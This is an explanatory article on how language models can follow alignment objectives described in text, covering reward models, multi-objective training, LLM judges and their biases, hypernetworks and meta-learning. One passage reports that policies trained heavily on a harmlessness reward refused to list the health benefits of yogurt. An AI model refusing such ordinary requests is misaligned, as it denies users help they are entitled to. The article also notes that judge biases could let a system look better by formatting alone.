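# Zero-Shot Generalisation to Alignment Objectives Described in Text

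## Objectives, rewards and instructions in text

An alignment objective is a quality or rule by which people judge a language model's answers, such as honesty, brevity or a ban on medical advice. Developers usually train a model on a handful of them. Researchers study zero-shot generalisation to alignment objectives by giving the model only a written description of an objective that was left out of its training and observing what it does. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples of the new objective and that the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed.

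Which of two answers is better can depend on the objective. Suppose a prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. Answer A explains in three paragraphs that chlorophyll breaks down, that the yellow pigments were in the leaf all summer, and that many trees make the red pigments in autumn. Answer B reads, "The green fades and the colours hiding underneath come out. Enjoy the show!" B is short and friendly, but it is wrong about the reds. A is better if the objective is accuracy, and B is better if it is brevity or warmth.

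### From preferences to a number

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer y to a prompt x, building the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy model, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π(y | x). Alignment training makes answers that people prefer more probable. Much of the data used for this is preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, two answers and a labeller's choice between them.

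A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is a second network, often a copy of the language model with a new output layer, that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(x, y). Labellers never supply that number. They only choose, so the training needs a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

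P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that two reward models, one for accuracy and one for brevity, give the leaf answers these invented scores:

| | Accuracy | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A (long, correct) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Answer B (short, warm) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The gap on accuracy is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that a labeller judging accuracy picks A 82% of the time. The gap on brevity is −2.5, so a labeller judging brevity is predicted to pick A only 8% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores in a column changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. To fit the scores to real choices, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the preference data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023)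 sets out this standard loss.

Three training methods recur in this field. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of those answers. It needs demonstrations but not comparisons between answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a fine-tuned model and fits a reward model to human comparisons of answers. The policy model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

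Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward RLHF maximises equals β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the best policy for that reward, π_ref is the model before this stage of training and β is a constant. The prompt term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's reward from the other's, so DPO can train the policy directly on the preference pairs, computing the reward from the probabilities of the policy and π_ref.

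### Several objectives in one sum

A single reward merges accuracy and brevity in whatever proportion the labellers happened to apply. Multi-objective training keeps them apart. Each answer gets a reward vector [r1(x, y), …, rN(x, y)], with one entry per objective, and the developer picks weights w1, …, wN that are never negative and sum to one. The training then maximises the average, over prompts and the policy's answers, of

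w1·r1(x, y) + … + wN·rN(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy matches its starting point and grows as the policy drifts away. The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit its errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and that the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied.

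With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on brevity, answer A scores 1.4 and answer B scores 0.7. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.0. A scores higher than B only when the weight on accuracy is above 0.625.

So the weights give real but rough control. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, point out that two objectives can require opposite changes to the parameters. There may then be no update that improves both, and a weighted sum has to favour one. A trained policy also remains specific to the weights used in training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves a version of this for a weak enough drift penalty. The policy then concentrates on the answers that are best under the training weights, so it falls short of the best achievable score under other weights that rank a different answer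 first.

Some methods make the weights adjustable after training. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) describes one that trains N policies, one per reward, and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants. *One Model for All* (2026) instead trains a single policy with a vector of preference numbers at the front of the prompt. Another variant, in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), weights some objectives and turns others into constraints.

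None of these helps with an objective that has no entry in the vector. If the developer now wants answers that suit a six-year-old, a third weight would have nothing to multiply, because r3 does not exist. Increasing the weight on brevity is a poor substitute, since "chlorophyll catabolism unmasks carotenoids" is brief but too hard for a six-year-old. The developer would then have to collect comparisons on the new objective, fit a reward model to them and train the policy again.

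RLHF takes a lot of work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the RLHF recipe. The team hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. This produced one scalar reward, which they say captured the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the labellers and the researchers. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that multi-objective RLHF took 1,892 GPU hours for a single 7-billion-parameter policy model. It describes earlier multi-objective methods as static, with objectives fixed in advance.

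### The objective as part of the prompt

The alternative is to write the objective down and hand the text to the model. Call the description d. The policy becomes π(y | x, d), the reward becomes r(x, y, d), and the Bradley-Terry formula keeps its shape:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x, d) = σ(r(x, y1, d) − r(x, y2, d))

One function now covers both columns of the table. With d = "prefer the more accurate answer", it should score A above B, and with d = "prefer the shorter answer", it should score B above A. To score answers for the six-year-old, the developer describes that objective in a sentence.

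*One Model for All* also puts the user's wishes in the prompt, but as a vector with one number per trained reward. Each number has meaning only because training tied its position to a reward. A sentence such as "use words that a six-year-old knows" consists of words that appeared many times in pretraining, the model's first and much larger round of training on general text. This gives the model some basis for interpreting the sentence even if no alignment example ever used it. Yang and colleagues built on this idea with MetaAligner, which rewrites other models' answers to fit the objectives named in its prompt.

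The formula accepts any text as d, but the training data constrain the model only on the descriptions they contain. Given a new description, the model could follow it, ignore it and produce what it has learned is a generally good answer, or treat it as a familiar one and answer the request about the six-year-old with plain brevity. All three behaviours fit the training data equally well. All the work on unseen objectives concerns what the model does when d describes something absent from training, and objectives can be absent to different degrees.

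In an encouraging early result, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code, answer questions about it and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. They took this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions. The evidence was qualitative, though, and it concerned new tasks. An objective is a standard that applies to any task, and a model may generalise to new tasks without generalising to new objectives.

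### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most experiments in this area use a language-model judge to decide whether an answer fits the description. The judge receives a prompt, one or two answers and a criterion, and returns a verdict. Yang and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4 the query, the system's answer, the benchmark's own answer and the objective, and asked which answer met the objective better. A system's win rate on an objective is the share of such comparisons it wins. Judges can also score one answer on a scale, or go through a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria.

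This evaluation is circular because the judge also works from a description of the objective, normally without examples, when it chooses which answer suits a six-year-old. If the judge and the policy misread the description in the same way, the win rate will rise and nobody will notice the error.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established the basis for this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. However, raw agreement overstates a judge's reliability, because two raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is defined as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is how often the two raters actually agree and p_e is how often chance alone would make them agree. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera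 and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges through about 541,000 judgments and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Ties probably explain some of that drop. The 85% excludes items that humans called a tie, and with two equally common verdicts, correcting for chance would give a kappa of 0.70. Even so, agreement on general quality is weaker evidence for a judge than the raw percentage suggests, and it does not directly show how well the judge understands an unusual objective.

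The known biases have changed since 2023, and some have shrunk.

**Position.** Judges may favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers in both orders, and GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first slot's share of wins departs from one half, and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a judgment does not expose the problem, since two of their judges were almost perfectly consistent from run to run and still had a position bias above 0.10. The standard remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a disagreement as a tie.

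**Length and formatting.** A judge's bias toward longer answers matters a good deal when the objective is brevity. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists they contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The 2026 results conflict. Norman and colleagues report a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for every judge, including Llama 3.3 70B. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that the same model strongly prefers longer answers, at +0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answer pairs, whereas Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Soumik's paper also contradicts itself about the sign of the effect, so the figure needs caution. His result on formatting looks firmer. Four of five judges strongly preferred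 markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) to plain prose with the same content, at +0.40 to +0.76, while two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time on a small subsample. A system could therefore look better on almost any objective just by adding bullet points.

LLM judges tend to favor their own output. Zheng and colleagues saw hints of this but had too little data to be sure. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested for it using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

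**Spillover between criteria** is perhaps the most troublesome bias for work on described objectives. A judge that rates an answer highly overall may mark it up on every criterion, a halo effect also seen in human rating. A system could then seem to improve on an unseen objective just by writing better answers in general. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its judges score one criterion at a time, though Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw criteria singly. Wording matters too: the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that safety judges change their verdicts after minor edits to a rubric, even when the behaviour being judged stays the same.

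The choice of judge also makes a large difference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in view. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but this figure is generous because the judges' own near-unanimous votes set the official verdict for 553 of the 600 items. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that let a wrong answer through, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. Two papers with different judges can therefore report different success on the same objective even if their systems are the same. Checking judges against human verdicts would help, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language-model judge had explicitly done so.

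## What counts as an unseen objective

An unseen objective is one with no examples in the alignment training, but tests of unseen objectives differ widely in difficulty. Suppose a policy model has learned accuracy, brevity and warmth, each from a one-sentence description, and must now answer the question about autumn leaves under an instruction that is new in some way. The table lists such instructions from least to most new.

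| What is new | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A weighting | "65% accurate, 35% brief", after training on 50/50 and 80/20 |
| A combination | "Brief and warm", after training on each only alongside accuracy |
| A paraphrase | "Don't waste the reader's time", after training on "prefer the shorter answer" |
| An objective of a familiar kind | "Use words that a six-year-old knows", another quality of style |
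| A kind of objective | "Give no gardening advice", a ban on a topic |
| An objective contrary to training | "Prefer the answer with more mistakes", for a teacher who wants an error-spotting exercise |

A model can handle a new weighting by interpolating between two weightings it was trained on, a paraphrase by matching it to an old request, and a new combination by doing two familiar things at once. These abilities are useful, but they don't show that a model can apply a standard it never trained on from the description alone. A strong test of that ability requires an objective that is itself new, whether it is of a familiar kind, of a new kind, or contrary to what training rewarded.

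Even then the difficulty varies. A model that treats the six-year-old request as "be brief and warm" will partly satisfy it. The ban on gardening advice resembles none of the trained objectives, and a generally good answer could break it by mentioning when to rake. The request for mistakes is the hardest to satisfy by accident, because a model that ignores the description and writes a good answer always fails. Failures on contrary objectives are harder to interpret, though. A model that refuses to write insults may be following its safety training rather than misreading the description. Developers may well want that refusal. Yang and colleagues warn that users could write sexist or racist objectives into MetaAligner's prompt.

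### Adjustable weights on a fixed list

Much of the work on multi-objective alignment concerns new weightings of objectives that the developer fixed before training.

*Rewards-in-Context* (2024) introduced the approach that later methods followed. It scores every answer in the training data with N reward models, rescales each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and appends the N scores to the prompt, each after a numbered marker. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to write answers that match those scores. A second round adds answers that the model wrote when asked for high scores, excluding those that scored low on every reward.

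The user supplies weights, and a formula converts them into target scores. In the version that the paper adopts, an objective with a weight of at least 1/N gets the highest score found in the training data. An objective with a smaller weight w gets

target = r_min + N·w·(r_max − r_min)

Training the model took about 10% of the GPU hours used by the multi-objective RLHF baseline. If accuracy is weighted 0.8 and brevity 0.2, the prompt specifies the maximum accuracy score and a brevity score 40% of the way up its range. The model can attempt any mix of the two. But the prompt has no field for a new objective, such as suiting an answer to a six-year-old, so adding one still requires a new reward model and more training.

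Users often don't know what weights they want. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small adapter that picks the weights from the prompt. Its training targets come from answers that people preferred. K reward models score such an answer, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

w_k = exp(r_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how far the highest score dominates. The idea is that a preferred answer reveals the right balance for its prompt. When the user weighted harmlessness and helpfulness equally, the resulting model scored 0.57 and 2.10, against 0.34 and 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context. The formula is questionable as written, because adding 10 to every score from one reward model would leave its ranking of answers unchanged but give that objective nearly all the weight. The adapter adjusts to new prompts, and users can override it, but it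 can only divide weight among the same K rewards.

In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose MEAL, a method easily confused with MetaAligner. Unlike MetaAligner, MEAL does not take objective descriptions as input. A "meta-learner" network predicts a weight vector from the prompt, and a second small network converts the vector into a form that the policy adds to its last internal state before computing next-token probabilities. Training alternates between the policy and the meta-learner. "Meta" here refers to learning how to set the weights, and every objective in the experiments had a reward model during training. In one ablation, weights computed from reward scores by a softmax did worse than random weights. This is some evidence against Preference Orchestrator's approach, but the comparison is imperfect because MEAL scored the model's own answers, while Preference Orchestrator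 scored answers that people had preferred.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into words. Their method, MAESTRO, opens the prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and adds a short description of each objective. Reinforcement learning then maximises the weighted sum of the rewards. What is new is how the training chooses its weightings:

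max over θ, min over α, of the average of w·r(x, y), with w drawn from Dir(α)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that sum to one, and α sets where the draws concentrate. As the policy improves, an adversary keeps adjusting α to favour the weightings on which the policy currently does worst. The policy needs this adjustment to handle new weightings well. Of the three fixed distributions that Lee and colleagues tried instead, the one that favoured even mixes did best for harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for humour against helpfulness.

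MAESTRO still trains on a fixed list of rewards, but its prompt can name an objective outside the list. Lee and colleagues tested this by taking a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changing only the opening text to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. As the weights changed, the transferred policy's scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's under the same prompts. They conclude that MAESTRO learns to act on a stated preference and is not tied to the objectives it trained on.

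This evidence is weaker than it looks. Helpfulness belongs to both pairs, so each test contains only one new objective. The objectives in each pair also conflict. On BeaverTails, one of the two dialogue datasets, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness rank two answers in the same order only 26% of the time, and those for humour and helpfulness only 36%. A policy that followed "20% helpful" and ignored the word "humorous" would therefore tend to score higher on humour anyway, especially since the humour reward favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. Lee and colleagues compared the transferred policy with the starting model and with a policy trained on the new pair, but neither comparison rules out the possibility that the policy ignored the word. A prompt with a meaningless word in place of "humorous" would have been a better control.

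### Borderline cases

Going by their descriptions, "factual" is a new objective for a model trained on "truthful". Factuality was one of six objectives that Yang and colleagues held out of MetaAligner's training. They define truthfulness as actively making known the full truth of a matter, honesty as not telling lies, and factuality as being correct and free of hallucinated statements. Suppose the question is why leaves turn red in autumn. Someone who sincerely believes that the red pigments were in the leaf all summer can say so honestly, but the answer is not factual. An answer that mentions only the loss of chlorophyll is factual but leaves out much of the truth.

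However, a model learns an objective from the scored or labelled answers as well as from the description, and the scores or labels can conflict with the description. MAESTRO describes harmlessness as avoiding harmful, unsafe or unethical content. On HH-RLHF, the other dialogue dataset, the harmlessness reward model also rewarded refusals, and policies with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness scorer, not used in training, penalised the same refusals.

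Whether "factual" is an unseen objective for a model trained on "truthful" depends on which answers were preferred in the "truthful" training data. If they were nearly always the ones with fewer errors, the model has already been trained on factuality under another name. To check, a researcher can have one judge compare the same pairs of answers under each description. If the verdicts agree on 95% of the pairs, "factual" is close to a paraphrase of "truthful", and only the other 5% can show whether the model distinguishes the two.

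If "unseen" meant absent from all training, including pretraining, hardly any objective that people can name would qualify. Yang and colleagues based their descriptions on Wikipedia's definitions, and a model pretrained on the web has very probably processed those pages. The usual definition therefore counts only alignment training. The question is then whether training on some objectives teaches a model to use another concept it already has as a standard for its answers. Having the concept isn't enough, since a model can define readability correctly and still use a term like "chlorophyll catabolism" in an answer for a child.

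Researchers can reduce the role of pretraining by inventing arbitrary objectives, such as "mention exactly one colour in every sentence", which few web pages present as a mark of good writing. Even the narrow definition is hard to verify if the backbone's developer already did alignment training on unpublished data. Researchers can then claim only that the objective was absent from the later training.

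Held-out objectives may also be too similar to the training objectives if the same people wrote both. Suppose a team writes 100 principles for a reward model in one week, trains on a random 80 and tests on the other 20. Even if no test principle appears in the training set, the two sets share vocabulary, sentence patterns and ideas about what makes an answer good, and many of the 20 will closely resemble one of the 80. At best, this split tests whether the model generalises to new objectives of a familiar kind, and with enough near-duplicates it only tests whether the model can handle paraphrases.

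MetaAligner is a mixed case because Yang and colleagues took the unseen objectives from other researchers' earlier work but worded the descriptions themselves, in the same pattern as the trained ones: a name, a colon, and a sentence about what the response should do. All fifteen descriptions, trained and unseen, name qualities that most readers would welcome, so none is a contrary objective. Holding out a whole category, such as every ban on a topic, or taking the test principles from another organisation's policy document is a more demanding test.

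### New situations and few-shot tests

Asking a model trained to be brief on science questions to write a brief legal letter tests a known objective in an unseen situation. Asking it to write about leaves for a six-year-old tests an unseen objective in a familiar situation. The early InstructGPT result on questions about code involves unseen situations, as does the ability of Preference Orchestrator and MEAL to choose weights for prompts not seen in training. A good experiment changes one thing at a time. If a model trained on English dialogue is told not to give gardening advice but does so in a Spanish legal letter, the cause could be the objective, the language or the type of text.

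Few-shot tests also need to be separated from zero-shot ones. In a few-shot test, the model gets a small number of labelled examples of the new objective, either in the prompt or as further training data. It can infer the objective from those examples even if the description is useless. After three pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred, for example, a model could guess that brevity matters regardless of the description. Success in few-shot preference learning is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn an objective from its description.

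The term "in-context learning" can mislead here because it often means learning from examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues attribute MetaAligner's zero-shot results to it, but their prompts held no examples of the new objectives. Test data can also leak through prompt selection. Researchers who try ten wordings of a description and report the one with the best test score have fitted the prompt to the test data, even though the model never received a labelled example.

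### What a sound split must report

A paper that claims success on unseen objectives should explain how the researchers split the objectives into training and held-out sets. The number of held-out objectives is hard to interpret unless readers also know who wrote the objectives, whether the split was random or by category, whether anyone removed near-duplicates, and what alignment training the backbone had already received, as far as that is known.

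The paper should also report how similar each held-out objective is to the nearest one in training. Similarity of wording is easy to compute but unreliable, because "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the shorter answer" differ by one word and require opposite verdicts. Agreement between verdicts is a better measure. Lee and colleagues calculated it by scoring the same answers with two reward models and counting the share of pairs that both ranked in the same order, where 50% is chance. If agreement is high, a model could succeed by following the trained objective. If it is far below 50%, a model could succeed by doing the opposite. This was possible in MAESTRO's transfer test, where the prompt turned down the trained objective, which could have raised the score on the new one. The cleanest test uses an objective whose agreement with every trained objective is close to 50%. Agreement depends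 on the sample of answers, which should come from a model that has not been optimised for either objective, as it did in this case.

Finally, the experiment needs a baseline without the unseen objective's description. When Yang and colleagues had MetaAligner correct answers for instruction following alone, GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness also rose. A score on an unseen objective can likewise rise without the model using its description. The simplest baseline gives the same model a generic request, such as "improve this answer", instead of the description. A stricter one uses the description of the closest trained objective.

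In a hypothetical example, a system's win rate on factuality is 40% before correction, 57% with the generic request, 59% when the prompt describes truthfulness, and 60% when it describes factuality. The new description of factuality adds one percentage point over the familiar description of truthfulness. A paper that reported only the 40% and the 60% would appear to show a gain of 20 points.

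## How training on many objectives could teach a model to use a new description

A model trained on two described objectives can memorise which behaviour goes with each description. Memorising gets harder with hundreds of objectives, and a general procedure for turning a description into a standard for behaviour may fit the data just as well. Training a model on many tasks so that it can handle a new one is called meta-learning, and here each alignment objective is a task.

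### Objectives as random draws

The formal version assumes a distribution D over objectives. Each objective o drawn from D comes with a description d_o and comparisons labelled according to o. L_o(θ) is the usual preference loss on those comparisons for a reward model with parameters θ and d_o in its input.

Meta-training draws n objectives and minimises the average of their losses. The real target is the average loss on objectives that the training never drew:

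R(θ) = average of L_o(θ) over fresh draws of o from D

More comparisons about brevity make the model better at judging brevity, but they do little to show how it will handle an objective outside the training set. Suppose a developer is choosing among K candidate models and has enough comparisons to know each one's exact error rate on each of n training objectives. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, gives at least a 95% chance that every candidate's average training error is within √(ln(40K) / 2n) of its average error on new objectives drawn the same way. With 1,000 candidates, that margin is 23 percentage points for 100 objectives and 2.3 points for 10,000. The bound is pessimistic, but it doesn't depend on the number of comparisons per objective.

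The model may also fail to learn to use descriptions if the prompts reveal the objective. For example, if every brevity comparison concerns a science question and every warmth comparison concerns a personal letter, the model can infer the objective from the prompt and fit the training data perfectly without using the description. Labelling the same pair of answers under several objectives prevents this, because the prompt and answers stay the same and only the description changes.

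### Three ways to adapt

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, learns a starting point from which a few steps of ordinary training suffice. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, set out its two loops before applying them to reward models. MAML splits the labelled comparisons for each objective i into a support set for adapting and a query set for checking the result. The inner loop starts from the shared parameters θ and takes one or more gradient steps on the support set:

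θ_i = θ − α·∇L_i(θ; support)

The outer loop measures how well the adapted parameters θ_i do on the query set, then moves the starting point:

θ ← θ − β·∇ Σ_i L_i(θ_i; query)

Here α and β are step sizes. The outer step differentiates with respect to the original θ, so it accounts for the effect of the inner step. The resulting θ may be mediocre at every objective before the inner step, as long as that step makes it good at each. MAML is a few-shot method because the inner step needs labelled comparisons. With an empty support set there is no gradient, so θ_i equals θ and the same model is used for every objective.

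A zero-shot method has to produce the new behaviour from the description without a loss to minimise. The simplest way is to put the description in the input. The network reads d, x and y as one sequence, and its attention layers let the description affect how it processes the answer. Gradient steps happen only during meta-training, when they train the network to use descriptions correctly. At test time, the network adapts to a new description through a forward pass.

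The other zero-shot mechanism is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Producing a whole language model this way is infeasible, as *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) notes, so that early system generated only small modules plugged into each layer. Most recent work generates LoRA adapters (low-rank adaptation), which leave a weight matrix W0 frozen and add the product of two thin matrices:

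output = W0·x + Bᵀ·A·x

*Parametric Skills* (2026) gives the procedure in its plainest form. A frozen text encoder g turns the description into a vector, the hypernetwork h maps that vector to A and B for every chosen layer, and the language model loads them and answers:

adapter(d) = h(g(d))

During training the language model stays frozen too. The error in its answers passes back through the generated adapter and changes only h.

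Together, a hypernetwork and the model it modifies are still a function of x, y and d. In practice, though, everything the description requires has to fit into an adapter, which the hypernetwork usually generates before the model receives the question. But the developer only has to generate the adapter once, and the description then doesn't take up prompt space in each query.

### What hypernetworks have achieved

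*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trained a hypernetwork on 479 tasks from a public collection, with 128 machine-written descriptions of each task. The hypernetwork then generated adapters from descriptions of ten benchmarks outside the training set, and the paper tested Mistral-7B-Instruct with these adapters.

| Method | Average score on ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct alone | 55.8 |
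| Description added to the prompt | 60.6 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0 |
| One shared adapter trained on all the training tasks | 66.3 |
| Text-to-LoRA, largest version | 67.7 |

The improvement over the unmodified model is 11.9 points, but the shared adapter, which is identical for every benchmark, already gains 10.5. The best estimate of the gain from tailoring the weights to the description is therefore 1.4 points, and the smallest version of the hypernetwork scored 65.9, below the shared adapter. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice question sets, like much of the training data. Code generation was the new kind of task. On its two benchmarks, the largest version of the hypernetwork beat the shared adapter by 3.8 points on MBPP and scored 0.4 points lower on HumanEval.

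The description did control the generated weights. In a separate experiment, Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork to reproduce nine adapters, each made for one benchmark. New wordings of the right descriptions gave an average score of 72.2, while descriptions from other tasks gave 51.4, worse than using no adapter (55.8). All nine tasks were in training, so this result covers only new wordings of familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, hypernetworks trained to copy existing adapters did worse than those trained on the quality of the answers, averaging 61.8 against 66.3. Charakorn and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adapters for similar tasks can have very different weights, so copying them gives the hypernetwork no smooth relation between descriptions and weights to learn.

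These benchmarks test new tasks rather than new objectives. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) come closer in *HyperSteer*. Their hypernetwork takes a steering prompt, such as a request to use the syntax of C or C++, and outputs a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the language model's internal state as it writes. They trained the hypernetwork on up to about 16,000 steering prompts and tested it on 500 others. GPT-4o-mini rated each of the language model's responses 0, 1 or 2 on following the user's request, following the steering prompt and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

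With the larger of two Gemma models, the best version scored 1.091 on prompts from training, about the same as plain prompting's 1.075. On unseen prompts it fell to 0.934, while writing the steering prompt into the input scored 1.091. The abstract's claim that the method performs on par with prompting therefore holds only for steering prompts from training. The bottleneck also appears here, because what a description requires depends on the question and a fixed vector can't adjust to it. With the smaller Gemma model, a vector computed from the steering prompt alone scored 0.373 on unseen prompts. Also giving the hypernetwork the language model's internal state on the user's request raised the score to 0.608.

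Newer hypernetworks can take longer and messier text as input. *SHINE* (2026) converts whole passages into adapters, so that a model can answer questions about a passage that is no longer in its context. *Parametric Skills* and *LatentSkill* (2026) do the same with written instructions for software agents, and *vSFT* (2026) turns a supervisor's comments into weight changes while an agent is working. These methods target knowledge and skills, so they are better evidence that text can be converted into weights than that a model will adopt an unfamiliar standard of quality.

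### A worked example with three features

A toy reward model makes it possible to see exactly when a new description works. Let φ(y) list three features of an answer (accuracy, brevity and warmth) and let the reward be

r(y, d) = w·φ(y), with w = M·d

The description is represented by a vector d of three numbers, as if it came from a text encoder. Meta-training has to find a three-by-three matrix M that turns d into weights on the features. It covers the descriptions "accurate", with vector (1, 0, 0), and "brief", with vector (0, 1, 0). For each one, M should put all the weight on the matching feature.

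These two objectives determine the first two columns of M but not the third, because both descriptions have a zero in the third position. Of all the matrices that fit the training data perfectly, the minimum-norm fit is the one with the smallest entries, so its third column is all zeros. Gradient descent on squared error gives the same result if M starts at zero.

This example compares two answers to the question about autumn leaves. The first, y1 = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), is accurate but cold. The second, y2 = (0.6, 0.5, 0.9), is friendlier but has a few errors.

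| New description | Vector | Objectives in training | Weights w | Score of y1 | Score of y2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Accurate and brief" | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | accurate, brief | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| "Warm" | (0.2, 0, 0.98) | accurate, brief | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| "Warm" | (0.2, 0, 0.98) | accurate, brief, kind | (0.2, 0, 0.98) | 0.278 | 1.002 |

The model handles "accurate and brief" correctly because the description is a mixture of two that it was trained on. It fails on "warm" because the vector for "warm" overlaps only slightly with that of "accurate", perhaps because both words tend to describe good answers, and M can use only this overlap. The model therefore scores warmth by accuracy and prefers the cold answer. The training loss did not reveal this problem. A third column of (0, 0, −1) would have fitted the same data and made the model actively reward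 coldness.

Adding "kind", whose vector (0, 0, 1) puts all its weight on warmth, fills in the missing column and reverses the result. A hundred more mixtures of accuracy and brevity would have left that column empty. The training objectives therefore need to cover the directions in which new descriptions can point, and having many similar objectives doesn't make up for a missing direction.

However, the repair worked by making "warm" close to a paraphrase of a training objective, "kind" (cosine similarity 0.98). In principle, a less similar objective can also provide coverage. Suppose the third objective is "brief, with a touch of friendliness", with vector (0, 0.9, 0.1) and matching weights. Its cosine similarity to "warm" is only 0.11, yet subtracting the known part for "brief" leaves enough to recover the third column exactly. But the recovery divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error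 in the training signal by ten. If noisy labels made the learned weight on warmth 0.05 instead of 0.1, the model would give warmth half its proper weight in every later description.

### What the theory guarantees

Jonathan Baxter gave the basic theory of learning from many tasks in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). He assumed that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution and that the learner searches for something they share, such as a set of features. With enough tasks and enough examples of each, a shared structure that works on the training tasks will also, on average, contain good solutions for a new task from the same distribution. Sharing also reduces the data needed for each task. If the shared features have *b* parameters and each of *n* tasks has *a* parameters of its own, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to *a* + *b*/*n*. With *a*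 = 3 and *b* = 300, a single task learned alone needs 303 units of data, while a hundred tasks learned together need 6 each.

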